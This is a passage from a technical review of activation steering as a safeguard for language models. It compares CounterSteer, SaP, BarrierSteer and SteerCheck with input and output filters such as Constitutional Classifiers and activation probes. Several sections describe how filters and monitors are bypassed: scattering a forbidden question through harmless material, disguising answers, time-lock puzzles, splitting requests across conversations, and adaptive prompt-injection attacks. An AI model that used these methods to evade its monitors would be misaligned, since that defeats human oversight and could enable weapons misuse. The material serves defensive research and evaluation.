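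Other abilities got worse even when steering stayed within the limit on those three tests. At the doses chosen for the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.63%, meaning the models predicted it less well. The mathematics figure is rough, since each test used 64 questions and only 14 of the 56 combinations showed a clear fall. Even so, an operator can't assume that a steered model has kept abilities nobody tested.

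*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. It measured how well each method made the model express a chosen concept and how it affected the model's fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation steering method was more effective than a well-written prompt without causing greater side effects overall. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the intervention, a trade-off that also applies to BarrierSteer.

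The side effects were often worse in languages other than English. When the team steered the smaller model with a simple difference in means, its fluency, scored from 0 to 2, fell by 0.26 in English and by an average of 0.58 in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With prompting, it fell by about 0.01 in English and 0.02 in the other languages. A safeguard tested only in English could therefore do unnoticed harm in other languages.

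For tone or style, these results favour trying a prompt before a steering vector. They are less informative about safeguards, because Yang and colleagues scored the concepts on ordinary requests, and an attacker may be able to get a model to ignore an instruction in its prompt.

### The cost of edits designed for safety

There is much less evidence about edits meant to improve safety. The most obvious risk of refusal vectors is over-refusal, but Raj's results suggest the opposite problem, that a dose low enough to preserve ability may be too weak to protect anything. At doses that kept ability losses within his 3-point limit, models writing free text had an average refusal score of 2.51 on a scale from 0 to 4 when steered toward refusal, compared with 2.62 without steering. The test used only 24 prompts per model, so the small fall may be chance, but it gives no sign that the vector increased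 refusals.

CounterSteer does better because it applies its edit only to tool results. The steered models kept at least 93% of their normal performance on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, but Russinovich reports larger losses on some tasks where the model has to reason over the steered text.

He found no sign that the defence worked by stopping the agent from acting. Where the undefended model sometimes failed to act, the defended model failed to act at most 0.75 times as often in the final tests. Where the undefended model always acted, the defended model failed to act in at most 5.8% of cases. Among the other defences he measured on the more capable models, those with lower compromise rates either lost 22 to 89% of normal performance or required fine-tuning.

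How much performance an agent loses to a steering edit depends on what it does with the text it retrieves. An agent that copies an invoice total into an email may lose little, while one that compares long contracts could lose much more. The operator needs to measure that loss on the agent's own documents, with every other steering edit switched on.

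## Can a steering safeguard be verified?

An operator can completely verify a simple steering hook and check the activations it produces, but nobody can yet prove that a steered language model will always obey a policy. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is easily confused with evidence for another.

| Claim | Best evidence available | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The hook ran as written | Tests of a few lines of code, with attestation that the server loaded them | The edit may not change the model's behaviour |
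| The activation met a stated constraint | A check after every edit, or a proof about the edit under stated assumptions | The constraint may not match the policy |
| The output obeyed the policy | Error rates on a sample of inputs, or a proof covering tiny changes to one input | Some other input may break the policy |

### Testing the hook

A fixed edit is small enough to meet Anderson's third requirement on its own. CounterSteer's hook stores nothing between requests and applies one formula to the tokens in tool results. A tester can give it known activations and compare its results with separately calculated answers. Russinovich also confirmed that requests without a marked tool result ran byte-for-byte identically with and without the hook installed.

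Hooks that contain a trained detector are harder to verify because, although the code is still short, what it does depends on the detector's weights. In BarrierSteer, the defence that scores activations as safe or unsafe, the networks for one small model have 23.6 million parameters in total. A tester can confirm that the server loaded the approved weights and calculated each score correctly, but can't tell from reading the weights which activations the detector will score as safe.

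### Learning a safe region

Before anyone can check that an activation is safe, someone has to define a safe region. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, presented a method called SaP, short for Safety Polytope, that learns the region from examples. A small trained layer first converts the activation into a list of features, *z*. The safe region contains every *z* that satisfies all of *K* inequalities, which *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) writes as

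φₖ · z ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K

Each inequality sets a flat boundary in the space, and the region inside all the boundaries is a polytope. Suppose there are two features and the inequalities are z₁ ≤ 3 and z₁ + z₂ ≤ 5. The point (2, 2) is safe because it satisfies both, while (2, 4) is unsafe because 2 + 4 is greater than 5.

Chen and colleagues trained the boundaries on text labelled safe or unsafe, so that safe examples fall inside all of them and unsafe examples fall outside at least one. The training didn't specify what any boundary should mean, but some came to respond to recognisable topics, such as kidnapping or bullying, which gives a human reviewer something to inspect.

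When an activation falls outside the region, SaP searches for the closest activation inside it. An exact search would be slow, so the software takes a limited number of approximate steps. The edited activation may therefore still be outside the region.

In the original tests, SaP reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama-2 7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B, with almost no loss of general knowledge. It did much worse when Tran and colleagues retested it on harmful requests that were absent from its training data. On Ministral-8B the rate fell only from 51.2% to 23.9%, and on Llama-2 7B it didn't fall (6.1% before and 6.9% after). A plausible explanation is that SaP's safe region fits its training requests better than new ones, although Tran and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method.

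Classifying activations more accurately doesn't guarantee a better defence. An ordinary neural network classified 97.3% of Llama-2's activations correctly, compared with 91.2% for the polytope, yet Chen and colleagues got better defences overall by steering with the polytope. They also acknowledge that their method lacks formal guarantees. Existing theory about how many examples it takes to learn a polytope relies on assumptions that are hard to check for a language model.

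### The smallest correction

BarrierSteer allows curved boundaries and replaces SaP's search with a formula. Its condition on an activation *h* and its change *u* since the previous token is

∇b(h) · u + α b(h) ≥ 0

The idea comes from control engineering, where a control barrier function keeps a machine in a safe state. The condition lets the machine approach the edge of the safe region, but only slowly. If *b* is 2 and α is 0.5, the score may fall at a rate of at most 1. At the edge, where *b* is 0, it may not fall at all.Write u₀ for the change that the model would have made by itself, and g for ∇b(h), the direction in which the score rises fastest. If u₀ breaks the condition, the smallest correction that satisfies it is

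u = u₀ − ((g · u₀ + α b(h)) / ‖g‖²) g

The hook then replaces the current activation with the previous one plus *u*. In Tran and colleagues' timing test, this took 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP with its usual 100 search steps.

A safeguard usually needs several scores, for instance one for cyberattacks and another for private information. BarrierSteer merges them into one:

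B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁(h)) + … + e^(−κb_K(h)))

*B* is never higher than the lowest individual score, so if *B* is at least zero, every score is too. Raising the setting κ brings *B* closer to the lowest score. If an activation's two scores are both 0.5, *B* is 0.493 when κ is 100. When κ is 1, *B* is −0.193, so the activation fails on the merged score even though it passes on both individual scores.

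### What the theorem guarantees

BarrierSteer's main theorem, Theorem 1, applies to the merged score. It guarantees that safe activations stay safe and that the violation for unsafe ones (the distance of *B* below zero) shrinks at least by a factor of e^(−α).

The theorem assumes that the scores change smoothly, which is true because the networks are built from smooth functions. It also assumes that, over one step, the activation behaves like a simple system whose movement the hook controls directly. Tran and colleagues argue that this second assumption is reasonable for a small step, but they don't claim that it describes a whole reply.

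A linear score removes any error from the approximation. Let b(h) = w · h + c, so that the gradient is *w* everywhere. Suppose the score is −1 at both the previous and the current token, and α is 0.01. The condition becomes

w · u + 0.01 × (−1) ≥ 0, so w · u ≥ 0.01

The new score is the previous score plus w · u. The smallest correction makes w · u exactly 0.01, so the new score is −1 + 0.01 = −0.99. The update satisfies the barrier condition, but the activation is still outside the safe region. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a single update might not bring an activation inside it.

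If every later update reduced the violation by the same proportion, halving it would take about 69 updates. Even that rate isn't guaranteed, because the model computes a new activation for each token. The edited activation isn't an input to the layers up to the steered one, so the edit can affect the next token's activation at that layer only through the choice of token.

The same rule corrects a sudden change much more strongly. If the previous score was 0.5 and the current one is −1, w · u must still be at least 0.01, so the new score is at least 0.51 and the correction cancels the whole fall. A low α may therefore work well when a model crosses the boundary abruptly mid-reply, but poorly when a jailbreak puts it outside the boundary from the start.

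An operator who needs every activation to be inside the region could guarantee this more simply by having the software recalculate the score after the edit and end the reply if the score is still negative. This needs no theorem or assumptions about how activations move, and it would also work with SaP. It would fully verify the constraint for that activation, but the learned region might still include activations that lead to harmful text.

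### When a safe region doesn't produce safe text

BarrierSteer's results show that the gap between activations and text can be large. The static attacks in this table are nine standard methods applied to harmful requests outside the training data. Over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Static attacks: before → after | Adaptive attack: before → after | Over-refusal: before → after |
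|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% (±23) | 28.0% → 32.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% (±2.6) | 20.4% → 21.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% (±0.9) | 41.6% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% (±1.8) | 27.6% → 29.4% |

The defence probably did poorly on Gemma against the adaptive attack partly because the training data included all nine static methods, though with other requests, but none of the adaptive attack's prompts. It did better on the other three models, especially Llama-2.

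The ±23 for Gemma is the standard deviation across five runs. That spread is so wide that the same recipe must sometimes produce a fairly good defence and sometimes a nearly useless one. An operator would have to test the exact networks on the server, because a good result for one set of trained networks doesn't carry over to the next.

The value of α matters just as much. Tran and colleagues report using 0.01 for the main results, but their figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama-2 match those listed for 0.1 in their appendix. On Gemma at 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence. This table gives the adaptive attack's success rate, followed by over-refusal.

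| α | Qwen2-1.5B | Ministral-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 56.8% / 28.0% | 74.4% / 15.8% | 66.0% / 33.0% |
| 0.01 | 24.8% / 29.4% | 61.3% / 15.5% | 73.0% / 35.0% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% / 60.1% | 19.6% / 21.0% | 53.0% / 32.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.7% / 66.5% | 11.3% / 68.3% | 64.0% / 33.8% |
| 1.0 | 2.7% / 76.9% | 7.3% / 57.9% | 67.0% / 34.2% |

On Qwen2, raising α improved security but made the model refuse most harmless prompts, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 55.7% at the lowest setting to 37.8% at the highest. Ministral changed abruptly when α rose from 0.1 to 0.2, with over-refusal more than tripling and accuracy on school mathematics falling from 62.6% to 10.3%. On Gemma, over-refusal barely changed, and the adaptive attack succeeded at least 53% of the time at every setting.

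An experiment with more scores raises doubt about how much the theorem explains. Tran and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 14 kinds of harm, merged the scores and reduced Qwen2's rate of harmful replies from 22.8% to 0.9%. They set κ to 0.01, which turns 14 equal scores of *s* into a merged score of about *s* − 264. An activation would therefore need enormous scores to count as safe, yet the training gives no reward for raising a score above zero. When they set κ to 50, the merged score closely followed the lowest of the 14, which best represents "satisfy all 14 constraints", but the rate of harmful replies was 7.6%. The better result at 0.01 probably comes from a stronger push on the activations, and they didn't report how that push affected harmless requests in this experiment.

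A reliable detector wouldn't be enough to verify the safeguard either. On Gemma, Tran and colleagues kept BarrierSteer's detector but replaced its correction with simpler edits. Static attacks then succeeded 18.2% of the time when the edit used a fixed vector and 12.5% when it removed a direction, compared with zero for the original correction.

### What a test without failures can show

Without a proof about outputs, an operator has to rely on tests. CounterSteer's 141 AgentDojo cases without a failure, which exclude delegated authority, are an example. By the Wilson interval that Russinovich uses, the upper limit for zero failures in *n* trials is

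z² / (n + z²)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 141 trials, this is 3.84 / 144.84, or about 2.7%. If the true failure rate were that high, 141 independent trials would all succeed only about 2% of the time. A one-sided limit, which asks only how high the rate could be, is slightly lower, at 2.1%.

The calculation treats the trials as independent, but AgentDojo builds its cases by combining tasks with attacks, so many cases share a task or an attack. If the 141 related cases carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, the limit would rise to 7.1%.

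It also assumes that the tester settled on one configuration in advance. Suppose a developer tries 20 configurations that each fail 5% of the time, and tests each on 50 cases. Each has about an 8% chance of a perfect score, so there is about an 80% chance that at least one will score perfectly. If the developer reports only that result, the safeguard will look much better than it is. Testing the chosen configuration again on new cases would correct this.

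Even with a larger sample, the limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. If a safeguard fails on one input in a million, 3,000 random tests have about a 0.3% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who finds such an input by other means can use it every time.

### Is it really this vector that works?

A reviewer may also want to know why a safeguard passed its tests. Almost any large change to a model's activations can change its answers, so a vector documented as an honesty direction may have passed by disrupting the model generally. In that case, there is little reason to expect the same result on other inputs, even where honesty matters.

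*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) audits a steering vector by comparing it with random vectors that disturb the model about as much. A random vector of the same length may disturb the model much more or much less, so the audit instead matches vectors by KL divergence, a measure of the difference between the steered and unsteered probabilities for the next token. It measures this divergence on unrelated prompts and adjusts the dose of every vector until the values are nearly the same, without using the behaviour under study to set the doses.

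The main audit tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy at one layer of Qwen3-14B, using 128 two-choice questions. Steering raised the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer by an average of 4.23 logits. Luo and colleagues compared this with three kinds of alternatives, using 320 of each.

| Alternative | How they made it | 95% of effects fell below | Number that beat the real vector |
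|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any direction in activation space | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Main subspace | Random directions within the eight along which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Scrambled | The real vector's example pairs, with the two sides of each pair swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Completely random directions had, on average, 26.5% of the real vector's effect, so disturbance alone can account for a good part of an apparent success. The real vector clearly beat the first two kinds of alternative, but its corrected *p*-value against scrambled vectors was 0.016, which missed the audit's strict threshold of less than 0.01.

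That near miss is hard to interpret because random swapping often leaves much of the original direction in place. A quarter of the scrambled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, and the four that outperformed it had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. In those cases, the audit compared the vector with a near copy of itself. Reversing the real vector changed the effect to −3.90, so the direction matters. But vectors with a similarity of only about 0.3 achieved 73% of the full effect, which is evidence against this being the only direction for the behaviour.

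The audit also looked at the questions where steering worked worst. Steering pushed at least seven of the 128 answers the wrong way (the seventh-lowest effect was −1.5), and the vector failed this part of the audit against all three kinds of alternative. Luo and colleagues had fixed the rules in advance and kept the overall result as a failure. They don't know how sensitive this part of the audit is, so they describe the result as a failure to establish that the effect is specific to the vector.

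A vector for continuing English text in French passed the audit on both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and one for producing less toxic text passed on DeepSeek but not on Qwen. All three passes would be in doubt if the random swaps departed even slightly from the audit's statistical assumptions.

For a safeguard, it matters more to test steering both when the user is wrong and when the user is right. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right, and scored two models in two ways. Steering against sycophancy improved the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but in three of them it also made the model worse when the user was right. Those vectors may have made the model more likely to disagree with people, which would look like honesty in any test where the user is always wrong.

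They also had people rate free-text answers. On DeepSeek, the vector helped correct false claims and did no unacceptable harm when the user was right. On Qwen, it gave no clear improvement. The language model they had planned to use as an automatic judge scored 0.56 on its accuracy check, below the 0.80 they required. Many reported attack success rates depend on automatic judges, so verification has to test the judge as well as the safeguard.

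### How far formal proofs reach

For a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a property ψ, formal verification tries to prove that ψ(f(x)) is true for every *x* in *X*, or to find an *x* for which it is false. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a test covers only the inputs someone tried.

The usual method calculates limits on each number in the network, layer by layer. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. The true value of z is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A simple verifier calculates that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, then adds those limits without accounting for how y₁ and y₂ are related. It therefore places z between −4 and 4, a range that is correct but twice as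 wide as necessary. In a deep network, this extra width builds up until the limits are too wide to prove anything. More careful methods keep track of the relationships but need a lot of memory and time. For one common type of network, exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Attention makes transformers harder to verify. An attention head is one of the parallel units that decide how much a token draws on each other token. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens, if the activations of both the current token and the tokens it reads can vary within a range. The problem becomes manageable if the current token stays fixed, or if the verifier considers only a list of specific token replacements. The paper's method gave tighter limits than a leading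 verifier on every head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. It can calculate a limit on how far a head pushes along a steering direction, which would help in checking a safeguard, but it works on only one head at a time.

Ataei also points out that existing verifiers for attention don't guarantee how loose their bounds are. When such a verifier fails to prove that a model is safe, nobody can tell whether the model is unsafe or the bounds are too loose.

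Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further and analysed GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, from end to end. They know of no earlier such result at that size. Their method can reveal differences that ordinary inspection misses. Earlier research had concluded that two attention heads in the model's first layer both detect repeated names. The method proved for all 60 sentences tested that tiny changes to the input would not shift the first head's main focus, but it could prove this for the second head on only one sentence.

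Zhang and colleagues let each number in a token's initial activation vary by only 0.001 or 0.002, about 3 to 7% of the way to the nearest different token. Such a certificate doesn't cover replacing even one word, and an attacker can rewrite the entire prompt. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per case. When the analysis covers several layers, it also depends on an error estimate from samples, enlarged by a safety factor, so these certificates are weaker than a complete proof.

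Covering every prompt would be a much larger task. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

Steering itself adds little to the difficulty, since adding a vector is among the easiest operations for a verifier to handle, but the verifier must also handle everything the model computes after the hook. Anderson's panel thought that 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. The comparison is rough, because a model's parameters are not instructions and they take part in a very regular calculation. But the smallest model that Russinovich protected has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and a proof about its outputs would have to account for the effect of all of them.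 By contrast, a policy engine that only checks tool calls can be small enough for a machine-checked proof.

Complete testing is still possible when there are few possible inputs. For example, if people can use a steered model only through a form with five menus of ten options each, there are 100,000 possible inputs. If the software also always picks the most likely token, a tester can run every input and check every output. That would satisfy Anderson's requirement for the exact configuration tested, but not for a later version that accepts free text.

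## How does steering compare with input and output filters?

A filter checks text and blocks it if it looks dangerous, whereas steering changes how the model processes or writes text. When a filter flags something, ordinary software blocks it, and the model can't reverse the block. A steering edit isn't final in this way. But a filter stops only what it detects, and when it deletes a poisoned email, the user also loses anything they needed from it.

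### How a filter reaches a decision

An input filter scores the prompt before the model answers, and an output filter scores the reply, often while the model is still writing it. Most filters are classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifier gives each text a score *z*, and the estimated probability of harm is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The operator sets a threshold, and the software blocks any text that scores above it.

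An output filter has to score unfinished text, so one odd token can cause a false alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the filter averages over four tokens. Scores of −2, −2, 6 and −2 average 0, so the single high score doesn't trigger a block. Scores of 3, 4, 3 and 4 average 3.5, so the filter blocks the output.

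Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Because attacks are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and 0.05% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones.

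If the service shows the reply as the model writes it, the user may already have some harmful text by the time the filter flags it. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if their filter flags any part of the reply, which they acknowledge may understate the attacker's success.

### A probe that blocks is a filter

Probes are easy to confuse with steering because both work with activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that read a middle layer of Google's Gemini models. If a probe's score is above a threshold, the system can take a protective measure instead of continuing the reply. A probe used to end the reply is a filter, because it only reads the activations and ordinary software does the blocking. Gated steering would instead edit the activations and let the model continue.

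Detecting a problem is often easier than correcting it. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes could flag likely false statements before the model wrote anything, but steering did not correct them in any of the seven models tested. In every model above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output detected false statements at least as well as a probe did, so the probe's main advantage was that it could flag them earlier.

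Russinovich found a similar gap when he tested AGRI, another defence against prompt injection. When AGRI's probe detects an attack, the system begins the model's reply with a passage of reasoning meant to lead the model away from the injected instruction. Under adaptive attack, the model often carried out the attack even though the probe had fired. Blocking the action whenever the probe fired would have stopped those attacks, but also harmless work when the probe was wrong.

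### Filters and Anderson's three requirements

An output filter can meet the requirement to be always invoked more strongly than steering can. If all text must pass through the filter to reach the user, the filter scores all of it, and the user never receives what it blocks. The operator still has to keep the filter in place, and even a leading developer failed to do so for 11 months.

A missing steering hook could go unnoticed, as disabled filters did at Anthropic, which uses classifiers to block its Claude models from helping with biological weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes the company's account. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use turned off the blocking for contractors giving feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had this access. The setting also turned off logging,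 so finding the dangerous exchanges required going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic later used a model to review the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards.

A separate classifier is fairly hard to tamper with because it has its own weights, so a customer who fine-tunes the main model doesn't change it. A probe can become less accurate after fine-tuning because it depends on the main model's activations. Neither kind of filter protects a downloaded copy of the model that someone runs without it. Attackers who can only send text can still search for wording that scores below the filter's threshold.

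Like steering, filters fail the third requirement. A tester can fully check the code that compares a score with a threshold, but the score comes from a trained network that nobody can analyse completely. Still, a filter needs a smaller proof than steering does. The proof only has to show that every forbidden text scores above the threshold, whatever the main model does, while a proof for steering has to cover everything the model computes after the edit. The smaller proof is easy for a list of banned words, but hard for harmful meaning because harmful meaning has no exact definition.

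### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented filters against jailbreaks are Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in Anthropic's paper of the same name (2025). They are trained on synthetic examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. The constitution allows help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making certain banned chemicals.

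According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. In a public contest, participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many questions.

Cunningham and colleagues then found two ways to bypass a system of this kind, which used separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material, such as a large program, and asks the model to reassemble the question. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings". Each classifier processed only the prompt or only the reply, so neither could reliably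 connect the disguise with its meaning.

The team's solution was an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the prompt. This improved security but cost 50% more to run. To cut the cost, they added a cheaper classifier that checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. The final version uses a linear probe for the initial check. If the probe's score is high enough, a fine-tuned copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

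z = 0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score)

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, combining the probe with the classifier worked better than either alone. Their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

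| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost relative to the older filters | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

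The clearest improvement is the large fall in cost. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The 0.050% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores live traffic without acting on it.

The improvement in security is less certain. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 48% chance of one or none. Even at the oldest system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between tests.

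In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got all eight answers out of the final system. That is a much larger test than any steering safeguard has faced, but it doesn't prove the system is secure. Nobody in the paid programme found such a jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Government institutes have also tested these filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the two institutes looked for weaknesses in several versions of the filters before the company released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

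More recent results are narrower. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported in July that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked one known jailbreak technique more than 99% of the time. Blocking this technique was important because it had prompted US export controls, but the figure doesn't predict how the classifier will handle new techniques.

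Attackers can also automate their search. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as its bug bounty participants combined. The company reported in October 2026 that it had met this goal, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. Such a system helps the defender find jailbreaks early, but a well-funded attacker might build one too.

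### Activation monitors in production

*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed systems that begin with a probe. A major reason is that probes need little compute, because they reuse activations the main model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that probes outperformed a language model used as a classifier, with less than one ten-thousandth of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion.

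Anthropic also has the model assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each reply, which prompts the model to report whether the conversation involved a harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations. A 1% false-alarm rate might be acceptable for choosing what to review, but it is 20 times the share of traffic that the final Constitutional Classifiers system would have refused. The assessment comes after the reply, so it can't stop that reply from being written. Anthropic has used it since June 2026 as one layer among several, and it has revealed large-scale misuse that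 other methods missed.

Monitors that read activations may become more necessary as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey wrote in December that concern about this unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent for Anthropic to improve, evaluate and deploy such monitors (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, which leaves less reasoning for a text-only filter to check.

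The probes in production use activations only to detect problems. They show that reading activations is reliable enough to be useful at large scale, but they provide no evidence that editing activations is equally reliable.

### Limits on any filter

Glukhov and colleagues' argument about encoded output concerns filters that read only the finished text. It applies less strongly to an exchange classifier, which also reads the prompt, where the user often has to explain the encoding. The problem remains if the user hides that explanation well.

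A filter with less computing power than the model can also miss a dangerous question that the model can decode. A time-lock puzzle hides a message so that recovering it takes a known amount of computation. Suppose a prompt contains a dangerous question locked in a puzzle that takes ten minutes to solve, and the filter has one second per prompt. If the puzzle has no shortcut, the filter can't distinguish the question from a harmless one locked in the same way, so it must block all such puzzles or let the dangerous question through. This assumes that the model can solve the puzzle and that no later check examines the result. If the model uses a tool to solve it, for example, a filter can read the question in plain text in the tool's output.

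Disguises can hurt the attacker too, by making the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions in the formats of two jailbreaks that split up the question and disguise the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% in one format and 49% in the other. The large difference between the two formats suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

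A probe or a steering edit may help here because it can act after the model has worked out the hidden question. However, a probe trained on ordinary questions may not detect a question worked out this way.

Some attacks, such as a false charge added to a bill, contain nothing that a filter could recognise as an attack. Steering has the same limit. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, the adaptive attacker succeeded exactly as often against the filter PIGuard as against CounterSteer. Requests split across separate conversations get past any filter that reads one conversation at a time.

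### CounterSteer and three filters on the same agent

Russinovich ran CounterSteer and three public filters through the same AgentDojo tests. The filters check tool results for injected instructions. These are the results for gpt-oss-20b:

| Defence | Compromised by fixed attacks | Ordinary performance kept | User's task completed during attacks | Adaptive attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
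| None | 48.3% | 100% | 55.1% | 67.3% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% | 71.6% | 17.5% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 100% | 31.1% | 52.7% |
| DeBERTa filter | 3.4% | 47.2% | 16.7% | 14.6% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% | 10.6% | 16.6% |

The 9.1% comes from a separate run of the configuration that scored 7.9% in Russinovich's main test. The undefended figures also varied a little between runs.

PIGuard and the DeBERTa filter stopped more fixed attacks than CounterSteer by deleting messages before the agent received them, but they also deleted 56% and 61% of harmless tool messages, respectively, which the agent then couldn't use. PromptGuard-2 deleted no harmless messages, but it missed many attacks, and the adaptive attacker succeeded nearly as often as with no defence.

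The best choice depended on the model. On Qwen3-30B, the adaptive attacker succeeded 36.0% of the time against PIGuard and 18.8% against CounterSteer. On Llama-3.1-8B, fixed attacks compromised 0.6% of cases with PIGuard and 5.0% with CounterSteer. PIGuard also kept 92.3% of Llama's ordinary performance, but the model completed so few tasks to begin with that deleting its messages did little further harm.

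Russinovich also compared CounterSteer with SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model on pairs of good and bad responses to injected instructions. This test used 8,640 pairs. The adaptive attacker succeeded 16.0% of the time against SecAlign, about the same as against CounterSteer. In a separate test with a shorter limit on replies, fixed attacks compromised 9 of 180 cases with SecAlign and 12 with CounterSteer, a difference that could easily be chance. SecAlign kept 90.4% of the original model's ordinary performance. Its clearest advantage was against changed arguments, where the fine-tuned model withstood the search on 17 of 18 samples. An operator who can fine-tune the model should therefore consider doing so before relying on steering alone.

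Russinovich, who developed CounterSteer, ran this comparison and put more work into tuning his defence than the filters. He tried at least 16 directions and 16 doses on gpt-oss-20b, but ran the filters through AgentDojo's standard code, which replaces the whole message when a filter flags it. *AutoDojo* includes a gentler version that removes only the flagged sentences, which might have preserved more useful data. The filters were also small. PromptGuard-2 has only 86 million parameters, so its results are weak evidence of how well a filter built from a modern language model would work. Russinovich released the outputs for each case, so others can check his scoring.

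### When steering adds something

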